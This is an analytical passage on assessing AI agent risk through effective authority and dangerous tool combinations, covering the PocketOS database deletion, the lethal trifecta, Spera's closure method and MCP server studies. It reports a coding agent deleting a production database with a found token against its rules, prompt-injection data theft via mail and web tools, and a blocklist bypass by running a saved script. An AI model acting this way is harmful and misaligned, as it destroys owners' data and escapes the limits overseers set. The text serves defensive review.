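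| | No description of effects | "Reads employees' mail and opens any web page" |
|---|---|---|
| **No label** | Neutral form | Description only |
| **"Read-only, internal"** | Labels only | Labels and description |

Comparing the neutral form with the labels-only form would measure how much the category labels reassure reviewers, and comparing it with the description-only form would measure the effect of describing what the agent does. The fourth version would show whether labels still reassure reviewers who have just read the description.

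Each reviewer should also assess some agents that really are low risk, such as a version of the staff assistant whose `fetch_page` can open only the firm's own public website. Otherwise, a form that made reviewers suspicious of everything would appear to work. If labels raise approvals of risky and safe agents equally, they have made reviewers more lenient, but if they raise approvals of the risky agents more, they have made reviewers worse at telling the two apart.

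Given the dispute over border bias, the researchers should record a numerical estimate of risk as well as the decision to approve. They should also record how long each review took, whether the reviewer opened the technical details, and whether the reviewer asked if the agent could send mail to an outside website. These records could show whether a label reduced scrutiny even when it didn't change the decision.

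Such an experiment would need more reviewers than most firms employ. Suppose 60% of reviewers given the neutral form ask about outside websites, compared with 40% of those given the labels. Researchers would need about 97 reviewers in each group, or nearly 400 for all four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could use fewer if each reviewer assessed several different agents. A firm could also use the same forms to test AI reviewers without recruiting anyone.

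## What an agent can do with what it holds

A review form that describes an agent's effects is harder to fill in than one that lists its permission labels, because the writer has to find out what the effects are. A credential's name can be badly misleading. In April 2026 an agent deleted a company's live database with a token the company had created to manage web domains. A reviewer needs to know what such a token's label permits, what its holder can actually do with it, and how much of that the particular agent is skilled enough to do.

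### Permission, authority and capability

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on secure programming, distinguishes permission from authority. A permission lets a program act on something it can reach directly. Authority covers every effect the program can cause, including those it causes through other programs.

Miller's example is `/etc/passwd`, a Unix file that lists user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob doesn't, but he can send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever he asks. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file, although someone inspecting Bob's permissions would find nothing wrong. If Alice instead accepts only corrections to Bob's own entry, his authority narrows to that one line. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms in *Permission and Authority Revisited*.

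The effective authority of a credential or tool is everything it lets its holder cause, directly or through other systems, whatever its label says. A capability also depends on the agent's skill. Write *A* for the set of effects that an agent's tools and credentials allow, and *C*(*m*) for the effects it can bring about when it runs on model *m*. Then

*C*(*m*) ⊆ *A*.

A weak model could hold a powerful token for years without working out the commands that would do damage.

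In AI safety, a "capability" is something a system can do, but the word has an older meaning in computer security. In Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003), a capability is a reference that a program holds, which identifies one object and carries permission to use it. A program can't forge the reference and has to receive it from something that already has it. Security engineers call systems built this way object-capability systems.

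### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case of misplaced authority. It involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it gave the program permission to write to any file in the compiler's own directory.

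That directory also held the billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which it was using. The code was correct until someone added the licence. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. An object-capability system avoids the problem because the user has to give the compiler a reference to the output file, and a user who can't open the billing file has no reference to it.

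In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved that object-capability systems and ordinary access control are fundamentally different.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) applies Hardy's story to AI agents. The staff assistant fits the story well because it acts with an employee's access to the mailbox, and prompt injection lets an outsider direct that access.

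Hardy's remedy only partly applies to language models. Tymshare's programmers knew which lines of the compiler served the user and which recorded statistics, but a language model receives everyone's instructions in one stream of text. If the firm gave the assistant access to a single message instead of the whole mailbox, an attacker could steal less, but the model could still follow the wrong instruction.

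### Ambient authority

Ambient authority is access that a program inherits from the account or machine it runs on. Miller and Shapiro open with an example of it, though they don't use the term there. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, respond to the mouse and perhaps save a game. On an ordinary computer it runs with all the user's authority, so it could also search the user's email and sell what it found without breaking any operating system rules.

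The Unix commands `cp foo.txt bar.txt` and `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` both copy a file, but they need different access. `cp` receives two file names, so it has to be able to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. On today's systems, `cat` still runs with the user's full authority, but it could do this job without it. The UT Austin lecture *The Confused Deputy* fixes Hardy's compiler the same way, with a small launcher that opens the debugging file and passes the compiler only that file.

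Coding agents usually run like `cp`, with the permissions of the user who starts them. An agent started from a developer's own account can typically read the developer's files, use saved logins and reach the same networks. These permissions rarely appear on a review form, because nobody decided to grant them. The staff assistant may have ambient authority as well. If `fetch_page` runs on a server inside the firm's network, it might open internal pages that outsiders can't reach, even though the firm meant it for the public web.

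### How a token for web domains deleted a database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. It kept its database with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is used for testing.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the company founder's account of what happened next. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The deletion took nine seconds,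 and the volume held the production database, the live data that customers depended on.

The deletion also erased the volume's backups, and the latest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

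Railway recovered all of the customer's data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through Railway's dashboard, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to the API. It has also delayed the deletion of backups, which the agent's command had made "look unavailable" in the interface.

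The danger wasn't limited to agents. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted a volume of production data with the same API call while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes, according to *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's forum that doesn't mention an agent. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. So Railway had recently been warned that the API lacked the dashboard's protection.

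### Purpose, scope and choice

PocketOS intended the token only for managing domains, but it gave access to everything in the account, across every workspace. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says that Railway's tokens have no useful scopes.

The software blog The Daily WTF created a token to check what permissions Railway offered. The token's scope depended on where in the dashboard the user created it, and even the narrowest kind could do anything within one environment. A project token created to change production's domains could therefore also have deleted production's volumes. A token confined to staging would have prevented the loss, but it couldn't have managed the live domains. Railway does offer finer permissions through OAuth, a system that lets outside applications act for a user, but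 PocketOS didn't use it.

The agent also chose to use the token. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. Crane asked the agent for an explanation and published its answer, which was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Daily WTF rightly objects that this is not a confession. A model questioned afterwards writes a plausible answer from the text it has, which here included the rules it had broken, so the answer is poor evidence of why the agent ran the command.

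The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS, which had left a credential in plain text where an agent could find it, hadn't understood how its backups worked, and had no recent copy of its data outside Railway. The blog doubts that an API should ask for confirmation, because calling it with valid credentials is normally enough to show intent. Users in sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete*, on Railway's forum, made a similar point about the exposed key and asked for scoped keys.

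Most of this criticism is fair, especially about the backups, since a firm can lose a volume in many ways that don't involve an agent. But people guard a credential according to what they think it can do. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known it could delete production data. A team that believed the token was for managing web domains would have had little reason to guard it more closely.

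### When a stronger model holds the same token

When a firm replaces the model behind an agent without changing the agent's permissions, the set *A* of effects that the permissions allow stays the same. But *C*(*m*) may grow, because the new model can find uses for a token that the old one would have missed. Whether this makes the agent more dangerous also depends on how often it attempts something harmful.

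If a model could cause *n* harmful effects with an access token, and the chance that it attempts any given one in a year is *q*, the expected number of attempts that year is *nq*. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that all the effects are equally bad.

| Model | Effects it could achieve (*n*) | Yearly chance of attempting each (*q*) | Expected harmful actions (*nq*) |
|---|---|---|---|
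| Old | 2 | 1% | 0.02 |
| New, somewhat better behaved | 8 | 0.5% | 0.04 |
| New, much better behaved | 8 | 0.1% | 0.008 |

The second model is half as likely as the first to attempt any particular harm but twice as dangerous overall. The third is safer than either. Risk can therefore rise or fall while permissions stay fixed.

Safety assessments of the leading models rely heavily on what those models can't do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Its argument begins with the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls this the most important claim in the report.

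In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July. But they based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

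If inability is what keeps the risk low, a more able model could raise it even if every permission and safeguard stayed the same. METR (2025) also relied partly on inability when it reviewed Anthropic's previous models, giving "the limited capabilities of Opus 4" as one reason for thinking that dangerous hidden reasoning was unlikely. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's rating of the risk has since risen from "very low" to "low". That is consistent with more able models raising the risk, although a rating can also rise because assessors have learned more about how a model behaves.

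It may be hard to tell when the protection ends. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly as models grow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR in November and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

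METR's October review has limits as evidence here. It was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review also concerns catastrophes, so a firm can't use it to estimate how likely an agent is to delete a database.

OpenAI's July evaluation is closer to a case where the permission is fixed. Its agents used ordinary permission to install software packages to create a message board and a route to the internet, which took considerable skill. But the incident isn't a comparison of a weaker model and a stronger one under the same conditions.

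PocketOS's loss supports the argument less strongly, because deleting the volume took one documented command. The agent may have failed because it didn't know what the volume contained, in which case a better model might have checked first. But Crane points out that PocketOS was already using Anthropic's flagship model.

A firm could test the argument on its own agents by giving the old and new models the same tools and credentials in a copy of its systems. To estimate *n*, it would ask each model to bring about forbidden effects. To estimate *q*, it would then give each model ordinary tasks with obstacles, such as a credential that doesn't match, and count how often the model did damage nobody had asked for. The second test alone wouldn't show what an attacker could get the agent to do.

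### Why a shell makes most categories meaningless

A shell runs typed commands, and a code runner runs programs. A single shell tool can read a file, delete a database or send a message to a stranger, depending on what the agent types. PocketOS's agent needed only `curl`, a common command for sending web requests. If a supplier honestly annotated an unrestricted shell under MCP, the annotations would match the cautious defaults, so a client would learn nothing from them.

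A shell also makes the labels on neighbouring tools irrelevant. Let *S* be the effects that the shell allows and *T* the effects of a file tool that runs under the same account. Anything the file tool can do, a command can do too, so

*T* ⊆ *S*, and therefore *S* ∪ *T* = *S*.

Removing a tool restricts an agent that has a shell only if the tool runs elsewhere with its own credential and the shell can't obtain that credential. Removing a local `delete_file` tool, for example, achieves nothing if the agent can run `rm`, the Unix command for deleting files. A reviewer also has to check for permissions that effectively grant a shell, as the Kubernetes permission `nodes/proxy` did.

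Railway now recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" with it. This is true at most of what the agent does through that server, because an agent that also has a shell could still find a token and send a command straight to the API. The MCP connection gives more useful protection by using short-lived tokens and leaving none on the user's disk, so the agent has less to find.

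Limits outside the shell still restrict what the agent can do. They include the account the shell runs under, the files and credentials that account can read, and the network connections it can open. Suppose the firm gives the staff assistant a `run_code` tool to add up figures from customers' emails. The form would list the tool as "runs code" whatever machine it runs on. On an isolated machine with no credentials or network connection, the tool can do little more than arithmetic, but on an employee's laptop it might read saved passwords and upload them.

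### Measuring effective authority

Listing an agent's current permissions is easy, but Miller calls it unsafe as a basis for approval because it doesn't reveal indirect access. Working out the agent's exact authority is usually intractable, since that depends on how every program it can influence will behave. Miller's solution is to calculate a larger set that is certain to contain the true one:

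actual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ topology-based bound.

The topology-based bound is the set of effects an agent could cause if every program passed on any access it has. If a forbidden effect is not in this set, the agent can't cause it by permitted means. An effect that is in the set may or may not be possible. The behaviour-based bound is tighter because it takes account of what some trusted programs actually do.

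For example, PocketOS could have put its Railway token inside a small service that accepts only requests to add or remove a domain. The topology-based bound would still include deleting the database, because the agent has access to the service and the service has access to Railway. Someone who had read the service's code could rule out the deletion.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed in 1975 that, under some sets of rules for changing permissions, it is impossible to compute whether an agent could ever gain a given permission. Miller explains that people often misread this well-known result as applying to all such rules. Researchers have proved that the question can be answered for at least three real designs.

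Policy analysers automate the review of written rules. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, for example, translates access policies into logical formulas and checks whether they would let anyone outside the organisation reach a resource. This covers every possible request instead of a sample. But an analyser checks only the rules it receives. An analysis of Azure's permissions would have missed the secret that Kalendarov's team obtained, because the service involved kept its own list of approved roles. Similarly, a rule that allows `volumeDelete` doesn't show that the call also deletes the backups.

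An attack-path graph follows access from one system to the next. Its points are accounts, machines, credentials and data, and an arrow means that whoever controls one point can get to another. BloodHound, a widely used tool, builds such graphs for Microsoft networks. PocketOS's graph would have contained this path:

agent → developer's files → domains token → Railway account → production volume → backups.

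A program can follow every arrow from the agent and list everything the agent can reach, in time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the arrows is harder. Nobody at PocketOS had recorded that an ordinary project file led to the production database. Scanners that search files for likely credentials can find many such links, but someone still has to work out what each one gives access to.

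The most direct method is to try the credential in a copy of the environment. PocketOS could have opened a separate Railway account with a dummy volume and a backup, created a token by the same steps, and used it to call `volumeDelete`. This would probably have taken less than an hour. It would have shown that a "domains" token could delete storage, that the API gave no 48-hour delay, and that the backups disappeared from view. The evidence is one-sided, however. A successful deletion proves that the token has the authority, while a failed one may mean only that the tester used the wrong command. Trials therefore give a lower bound:

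demonstrated effects ⊆ actual authority ⊆ topology-based bound.

The effects that lie between the two bounds are the ones that a reviewer still has to investigate.

The copy has to be cut off from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the test environment connected, and in four incidents Claude models broke into real companies' systems. A tester should try to reach an outside address from the copy before giving an agent anything to use there, and issue new credentials that work nowhere else.

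## Why tools that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Testing a credential in a copy of the firm's systems shows what that one credential can do. Some effects appear only when an agent has two or more tools, so a reviewer who examines each tool separately will miss them. Security engineers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share a computer.

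### The Bell-LaPadula model

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked at MITRE, a research organisation that serves the US government. In their model, every file has a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret, and every user has a clearance. Nobody can read a file above their clearance. A second rule restricts writing. If a program can read file *a* and write to file *b* at the same time, the model requires

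level(*a*) ≤ level(*b*).

A program that has a secret file open can therefore write to another secret file or a top secret one, but not to an unclassified one.

The Bell-LaPadula model forbids a program from having both read access to a secret file and write access to a public one, though either is harmless without the other. The rule can't stop an officer with a secret clearance from repeating secrets, but Bell and LaPadula were worried about the officer's software. Someone could hide a Trojan horse in a text editor, and with both permissions, that code could quietly copy secrets into a file anyone can read.

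The staff assistant breaks this rule because it can read a confidential mailbox, and `fetch_page` sends information to public web servers in the addresses it requests. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, a fetch is a write as well as a read, regardless of its MCP annotation. A strict application of their model would stop the assistant from opening any outside page while it could read mail, even if no attacker was involved, and would rule out many useful agents. The model allows exceptions for "trusted subjects", programs that someone has checked and found not to leak, but a language model that may follow instructions in a stranger's email is a poor candidate for such an exception.

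### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a narrower danger. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside.

The untrusted content serves the same purpose as the Trojan horse, but an attacker no longer has to get code onto the victim's computer, because a sentence in an email may be enough.

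Many tools supply more than one of the three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An email inbox, for example, holds private messages as well as untrusted ones from strangers. In one attack that Willison describes, GitHub's own MCP server supplied all three. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and create pull requests that exposed that code.

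Vendors usually fix such a leak in their own product by closing the channel through which the data escaped. But Willison points out that no vendor can do this for a user who combines a mail tool from one supplier with a web tool from another. In discussing their own annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers likewise write that a tool called `search_emails` is neither safe nor dangerous in itself, because the risk depends on what other tools the agent has in that session.

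The trifecta is more lenient than Bell and LaPadula's rule because it permits an agent to read secrets and contact the web if no outsider can write anything the agent reads. It therefore leaves out accidents, such as an agent putting a customer's name into a web search unprompted. It also covers only data theft. PocketOS lost its database without any attacker, and a false bank account number can cause harm even if no private data leaves the firm.

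### Computing what a set of tools can reach

With three tools, a reviewer can look for the three ingredients by eye. With forty tools, and effects that take several steps to appear, a procedure helps. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, sets one out. (Cosimo Spera works for the company Minerva CQ, and describes the method as protected by a provisional patent.)

The procedure needs a starting set *A* of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule has the form *S* → *t*, meaning that the capabilities in *S* together give capability *t*. The closure of *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that the agent can reach from *A* by applying the rules as often as possible. To compute it:

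1. Start with *C*₀ = *A*.
2. Find every rule whose conditions are all in the current set, and add its result.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols,

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ {*t* : there is a rule *S* → *t* with *S* ⊆ *C*ᵢ}.

The process never removes a capability from the set, so with *n* capabilities in total it finishes within *n* rounds. A faster version keeps a count of each rule's unmet conditions. Each time the agent gains a capability, the count drops by one for every rule that needs it, and a rule fires when its count reaches zero. The running time is at most proportional to *n* + *mk*, where *m* is the number of rules and *k* is the largest number of conditions in any rule. Spera's *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that the rules translate exactly into a simple form of Datalog, a database query language, so a firm could use existing methods to update the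 result when one rule changes.

The reviewer also chooses a set *F* of forbidden outcomes. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing in *F*. Whether a set counts as safe therefore depends on which rules and forbidden outcomes someone has written down.

### The staff assistant, tool by tool

Seven rules are enough for the staff assistant, with one forbidden outcome, a leak of private data.

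| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| `search_mail` → private data | The mailbox is confidential |
| `search_mail` → outside text | Anyone can email an employee |
| `read_wiki` → private data | The wiki is for employees only |
| `fetch_page` → outside text | Anyone can publish a web page |
| `fetch_page` → outward channel | A web address can carry data to the server |
| outside text → steerable | The agent may follow instructions in what it reads |
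| steerable + private data + outward channel → leak | An attacker can direct the agent to send the data |

Suppose the agent has only `search_mail` and `fetch_page`. Together, these tools give it access to private data, text written by outsiders and a way to send data out. Outsiders can steer the agent through the text it reads, and so can make it leak the private data. An attacker would email an employee and wait for the agent to find the message during a search. The message would contain instructions to find a recent invoice and open a web address containing its details, which would send them to the attacker.

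Three tools have eight possible subsets, including the empty one.

| Tools | What the agent gains | Leak? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No |
| `search_mail` | Private data, outside text, steerable | No |
| `read_wiki` | Private data | No |
| `fetch_page` | Outside text, outward channel, steerable | No |
| `search_mail`, `read_wiki` | Private data, outside text, steerable | No |
| `search_mail`, `fetch_page` | All of these | Yes |
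| `read_wiki`, `fetch_page` | All of these | Yes |
| All three | All of these | Yes |

Each of the three tools is safe alone, and `search_mail` and `read_wiki` are safe together. But an agent that has the third tool and either or both of these can leak data. Three of the eight possible subsets are therefore unsafe, even though every tool in them is correctly labelled read-only.

A minimal unsafe set is a combination of tools that can reach a forbidden outcome, but can't if any one of them is removed. The staff assistant has two such sets, `search_mail` with `fetch_page` and `read_wiki` with `fetch_page`. The full set of three tools is unsafe but not minimal, because it can still leak mail without `read_wiki`. Removing `search_mail`, which looks like the most sensitive tool, would protect the mail but not the wiki. An attacker could still put instructions on a web page that lead the assistant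 to send out the wiki's contents through `fetch_page`.

The answer depends on judgments that a reviewer can dispute. For example, if the firm decided that nothing on its wiki was worth protecting, it would drop the third rule. That would remove the second minimal unsafe set and leave two of the eight subsets unsafe.

### Why approving tools one at a time gives no guarantee

Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule:

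{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*, where *f* is forbidden.

An agent with only *u*₁ can't trigger the rule, so cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe. The same is true of an agent with only *u*₂. But an agent with both can trigger it, so cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which contains the forbidden outcome *f*. A firm that approves each tool separately therefore has no guarantee that an agent with all of them is safe.

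Tools that are safe alone can be unsafe together only if at least one rule has two or more conditions. If every rule had just one, each capability the agent gained would trace back to a single starting tool. A combination of tools would then give the agent only the capabilities that the tools give it separately, so checking them one at a time would be enough. For the staff assistant, six of the seven rules have a single condition, and the leak comes from the seventh, which has more than one.

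Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set is safe. Removing a capability can't cause any additional rule to fire, so if the larger set can't reach a forbidden outcome, neither can the smaller one. A firm can therefore let a project team remove tools from an approved agent without a new review, but adding tools requires one. An exception is a tool that acts as a safeguard, such as one that asks a manager to confirm a payment. Removing that tool could make the agent more dangerous even though its closure shrinks, because the rules only add capabilities and so can't represent a harm that a tool prevents.

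The same reasoning applies to several agents. Suppose the firm gave `search_mail` to one agent and `fetch_page` to another. If the two can pass each other anything they read, a reviewer has to treat them as one agent with both tools. By Spera's criterion, a group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. The criterion assumes the agents can share everything they read, so it may overstate the danger if they can exchange only, say, a yes or a no.

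### Two mistakes in the theory

Two other results in Spera's paper are wrong, and both errors matter to someone who wants to use the method.

One is a claim of diminishing returns. Spera measures how much a set of new capabilities *B* adds to an agent as

*g*(*B*) = |cl(*A* ∪ *B*)| − |cl(*A*)|,

where the bars count members, and states that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. The paper's own three-node example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, *u*₁ adds one capability and so does *u*₂, but together they add three. If returns diminished, two capabilities that add one each could add at most two together. Spera's proof takes the property to hold for every closure of this kind, which it doesn't.

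A tool can add more capabilities to an agent that already has other tools, so it would be a mistake for a reviewer to worry less about each new tool as an agent grows. In the staff assistant example, giving `fetch_page` to an agent with no tools adds four capabilities: the tool itself, outside text, an outward channel and being steerable. Giving it to an agent that already has `read_wiki` adds those four and the leak.

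The error also invalidates Spera's guarantee that a greedy search, which repeatedly picks whichever capability adds most, will find at least 63% of the largest possible gain. Suppose *u*₁ and *u*₂ together unlock ten further capabilities but unlock nothing separately, while two unrelated tools unlock one capability each. Allowed two picks, the greedy search takes the two unrelated tools, for a gain of four, counting the tools themselves. The best pair, *u*₁ and *u*₂, gains twelve. A reviewer who looked for dangerous additions this way would miss that pair.

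The other mistake makes the method sound harder than it is. Spera states that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would put it among problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. But the test is easy:

1. Compute the closure of the set, and confirm that it contains a forbidden outcome.
2. Remove one member, compute the closure again, and confirm that it is safe. Do this for each member in turn.

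Smaller subsets don't need to be checked, because every subset of a safe set is safe. Checking a set of *b* tools therefore takes at most *b* + 1 closures, or three for `search_mail` and `fetch_page`, and each closure is fast to compute. The problem therefore can't be coNP-complete unless P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Spera's follow-up repeats the claim, but elsewhere traces it to research on *listing* all the minimal sets, which is a different task and can produce a very long list. If a harm requires 20 conditions and the agent has two different tools that can meet each one, choosing one tool per condition gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, minimal unsafe sets from only 40 tools. The leak rule produces far fewer. It has three conditions, each of which a single tool can meet, so a minimal set has no more than three members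 and 40 tools can produce at most 9,880 sets. A computer can easily check that many.

### How common dangerous combinations are

Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks contained a joint dependency, a step that needs two or more things at once. Such a step need not be hazardous. In the paper's worked example, an agent planning a trip to Paris can find the best price only once it has the traveller's profile, the flights and the hotels. The figure is evidence that rules with several conditions are common in ordinary work, and checking tools one at a time can fail when such rules apply. It rests largely on an automatic method of spotting joint dependencies, which Spera had not yet tested on the two further benchmarks planned for it.

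Three sources give better evidence of how often dangerous combinations occur. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers with a total of 12,230 tools. They looked for the three ingredients of the trifecta and ran the suspicious tools to see whether they worked as described. About 27% of the servers supplied at least one ingredient, but only two supplied all three.

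A firm that reviewed servers one at a time would therefore find almost nothing wrong, but servers that pass such a review can still be unsafe when installed together. The chances below are based on Zhao and colleagues' counts and apply to a user who picks servers at random.

| Servers installed | Chance that they supply all three ingredients |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

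People don't pick servers at random, and someone who wants help with mail and web research will assemble the trifecta with just two. The counts are also probably low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers found hard to obtain, and others didn't run reliably.

An attack can fail even when an agent has the tools that make it possible. Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains of tools and planted instructions in outside content, and nine of the chains leaked data at least once in ten attempts. But when they tried one chain on seven model settings, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attempt.

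Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, searched the code of 10,121 servers for flaws, including ones that an attacker can exploit only by combining several tools from the same server. In one example, a server offers `execute_command`, which blocks any command containing a forbidden word such as `rm`, and `write_file`, which only creates files. An attacker uses `write_file` to save a script that contains `rm`, then uses `execute_command` to run the script. The command to run the script contains no forbidden word, so it passes the check and the script deletes the files.

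The program produced 27,123 reports, most of them unconfirmed, and 31% involved a chain of tools. The researchers checked the reports for a sample of 100 servers by hand and confirmed 19 of the 20 chains, on nine of the servers. They then tried to produce each effect with only the last tool in the chain and failed all 19 times, which is direct evidence that the harm came from combining the tools. The count is incomplete. With its filters off, the program found eight more genuine chains in the same sample, along with many false alarms, and it did not look for chains that span more than one server.

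*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of skills, which are instruction files and scripts that users add to an agent. A scanner labelled each of 1,520 skills with what it could do, such as read files or contact the network, and looked for ten forbidden combinations of these abilities. Individually, 651 skills passed, but the scanner flagged 22% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills.

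A human auditor, helped by two language models, checked 200 of the flagged matches. The results imply that about 18% of the flagged matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%) and the rest were false alarms. Wang and colleagues estimate that around 4% of all the pairs are dangerous, though this depends on an assumption about pairs that match several forbidden combinations. That would be more than 8,000 pairs, and a scan of individual skills could not have found any of them.

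They also tested whether a dangerous pair made models more willing to do harm. They gave each of six models the same request to download and run a script, but varied which skills were installed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills and in 11 of 18 with the dangerous pair. The pair therefore determined what an agent could reach but did not make it more willing to act. A closure likewise shows only what an agent can reach.

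### When no program can give the answer

The impossibility result that Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman published in full in 1976 seems to rule out this kind of analysis. They described a computer's permissions as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might act on. Each cell lists rights, such as read, write or own. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it, or by adding rows and columns.

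The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a table cell that lacks it. The proof that no program can answer this question for every such system uses a table that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the cells record the symbols on the machine's tape, each command carries out one step, and a special right appears only if the machine halts. A program that could always answer the safety question could also determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

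Closure avoids this result because its list of capabilities is fixed, so the calculation has to stop. The imitation Turing machine, by contrast, needs unlimited tape, so the system has to be able to keep creating new rows. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman also found that the question becomes answerable if each command makes only a single change to the table.

Some agents create accounts, access tokens or further agents. A reviewer can keep the list of capabilities fixed by treating "can issue tokens" as one capability and adding a rule that it gives everything any of those tokens could permit. The calculation then finishes, but it may flag harms that could never happen. Miller's outer bound on a program's authority has the same trade-off.

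### An elementary theorem and rules that someone has to write

A sceptic could call Spera's theorem trivial, because people already know that two safe things, such as bleach and ammonia, can be dangerous together. Spera concedes that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the phenomenon isn't new to mathematics, but claims to give the first formal proof for combinations of AI capabilities. Wang and colleagues cite a related result from the 1980s, when Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each keep secret activity from affecting what outsiders see, but lose that property when connected.

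The theorem also shows only that unsafe unions exist, not which combinations are dangerous or how common they are, so on its own it wouldn't justify a reviewer's time. It would be harder but more useful to prove conditions under which secure tools stay secure when combined. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes such proofs for MCP as an open problem.

A more serious objection is that someone has to know the rules in advance. Suppose the staff assistant's chat window loads images from the web automatically, as the programs that displayed Copilot Cowork's messages did. Merely displaying an answer can then send data out, so the agent has an outward channel before it has any tools. Adding that one rule changes the results:

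| | Without the image rule | With the image rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe subsets | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Minimal unsafe sets | `search_mail` + `fetch_page`; `read_wiki` + `fetch_page` | `search_mail` alone; `read_wiki` + `fetch_page` |

`search_mail` is now unsafe by itself. A reviewer who had never heard of the image trick would have computed the closure correctly and still approved a mail assistant that could leak. The method can't discover new kinds of attack, so a "safe" result means only that the known rules don't lead to harm.

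This is a real limit, but a reviewer who works by label needs the same knowledge and has no place to record it. Once someone writes down the image rule, it applies to every agent the firm runs with that chat window, and the firm can recompute the results for all of them at once.

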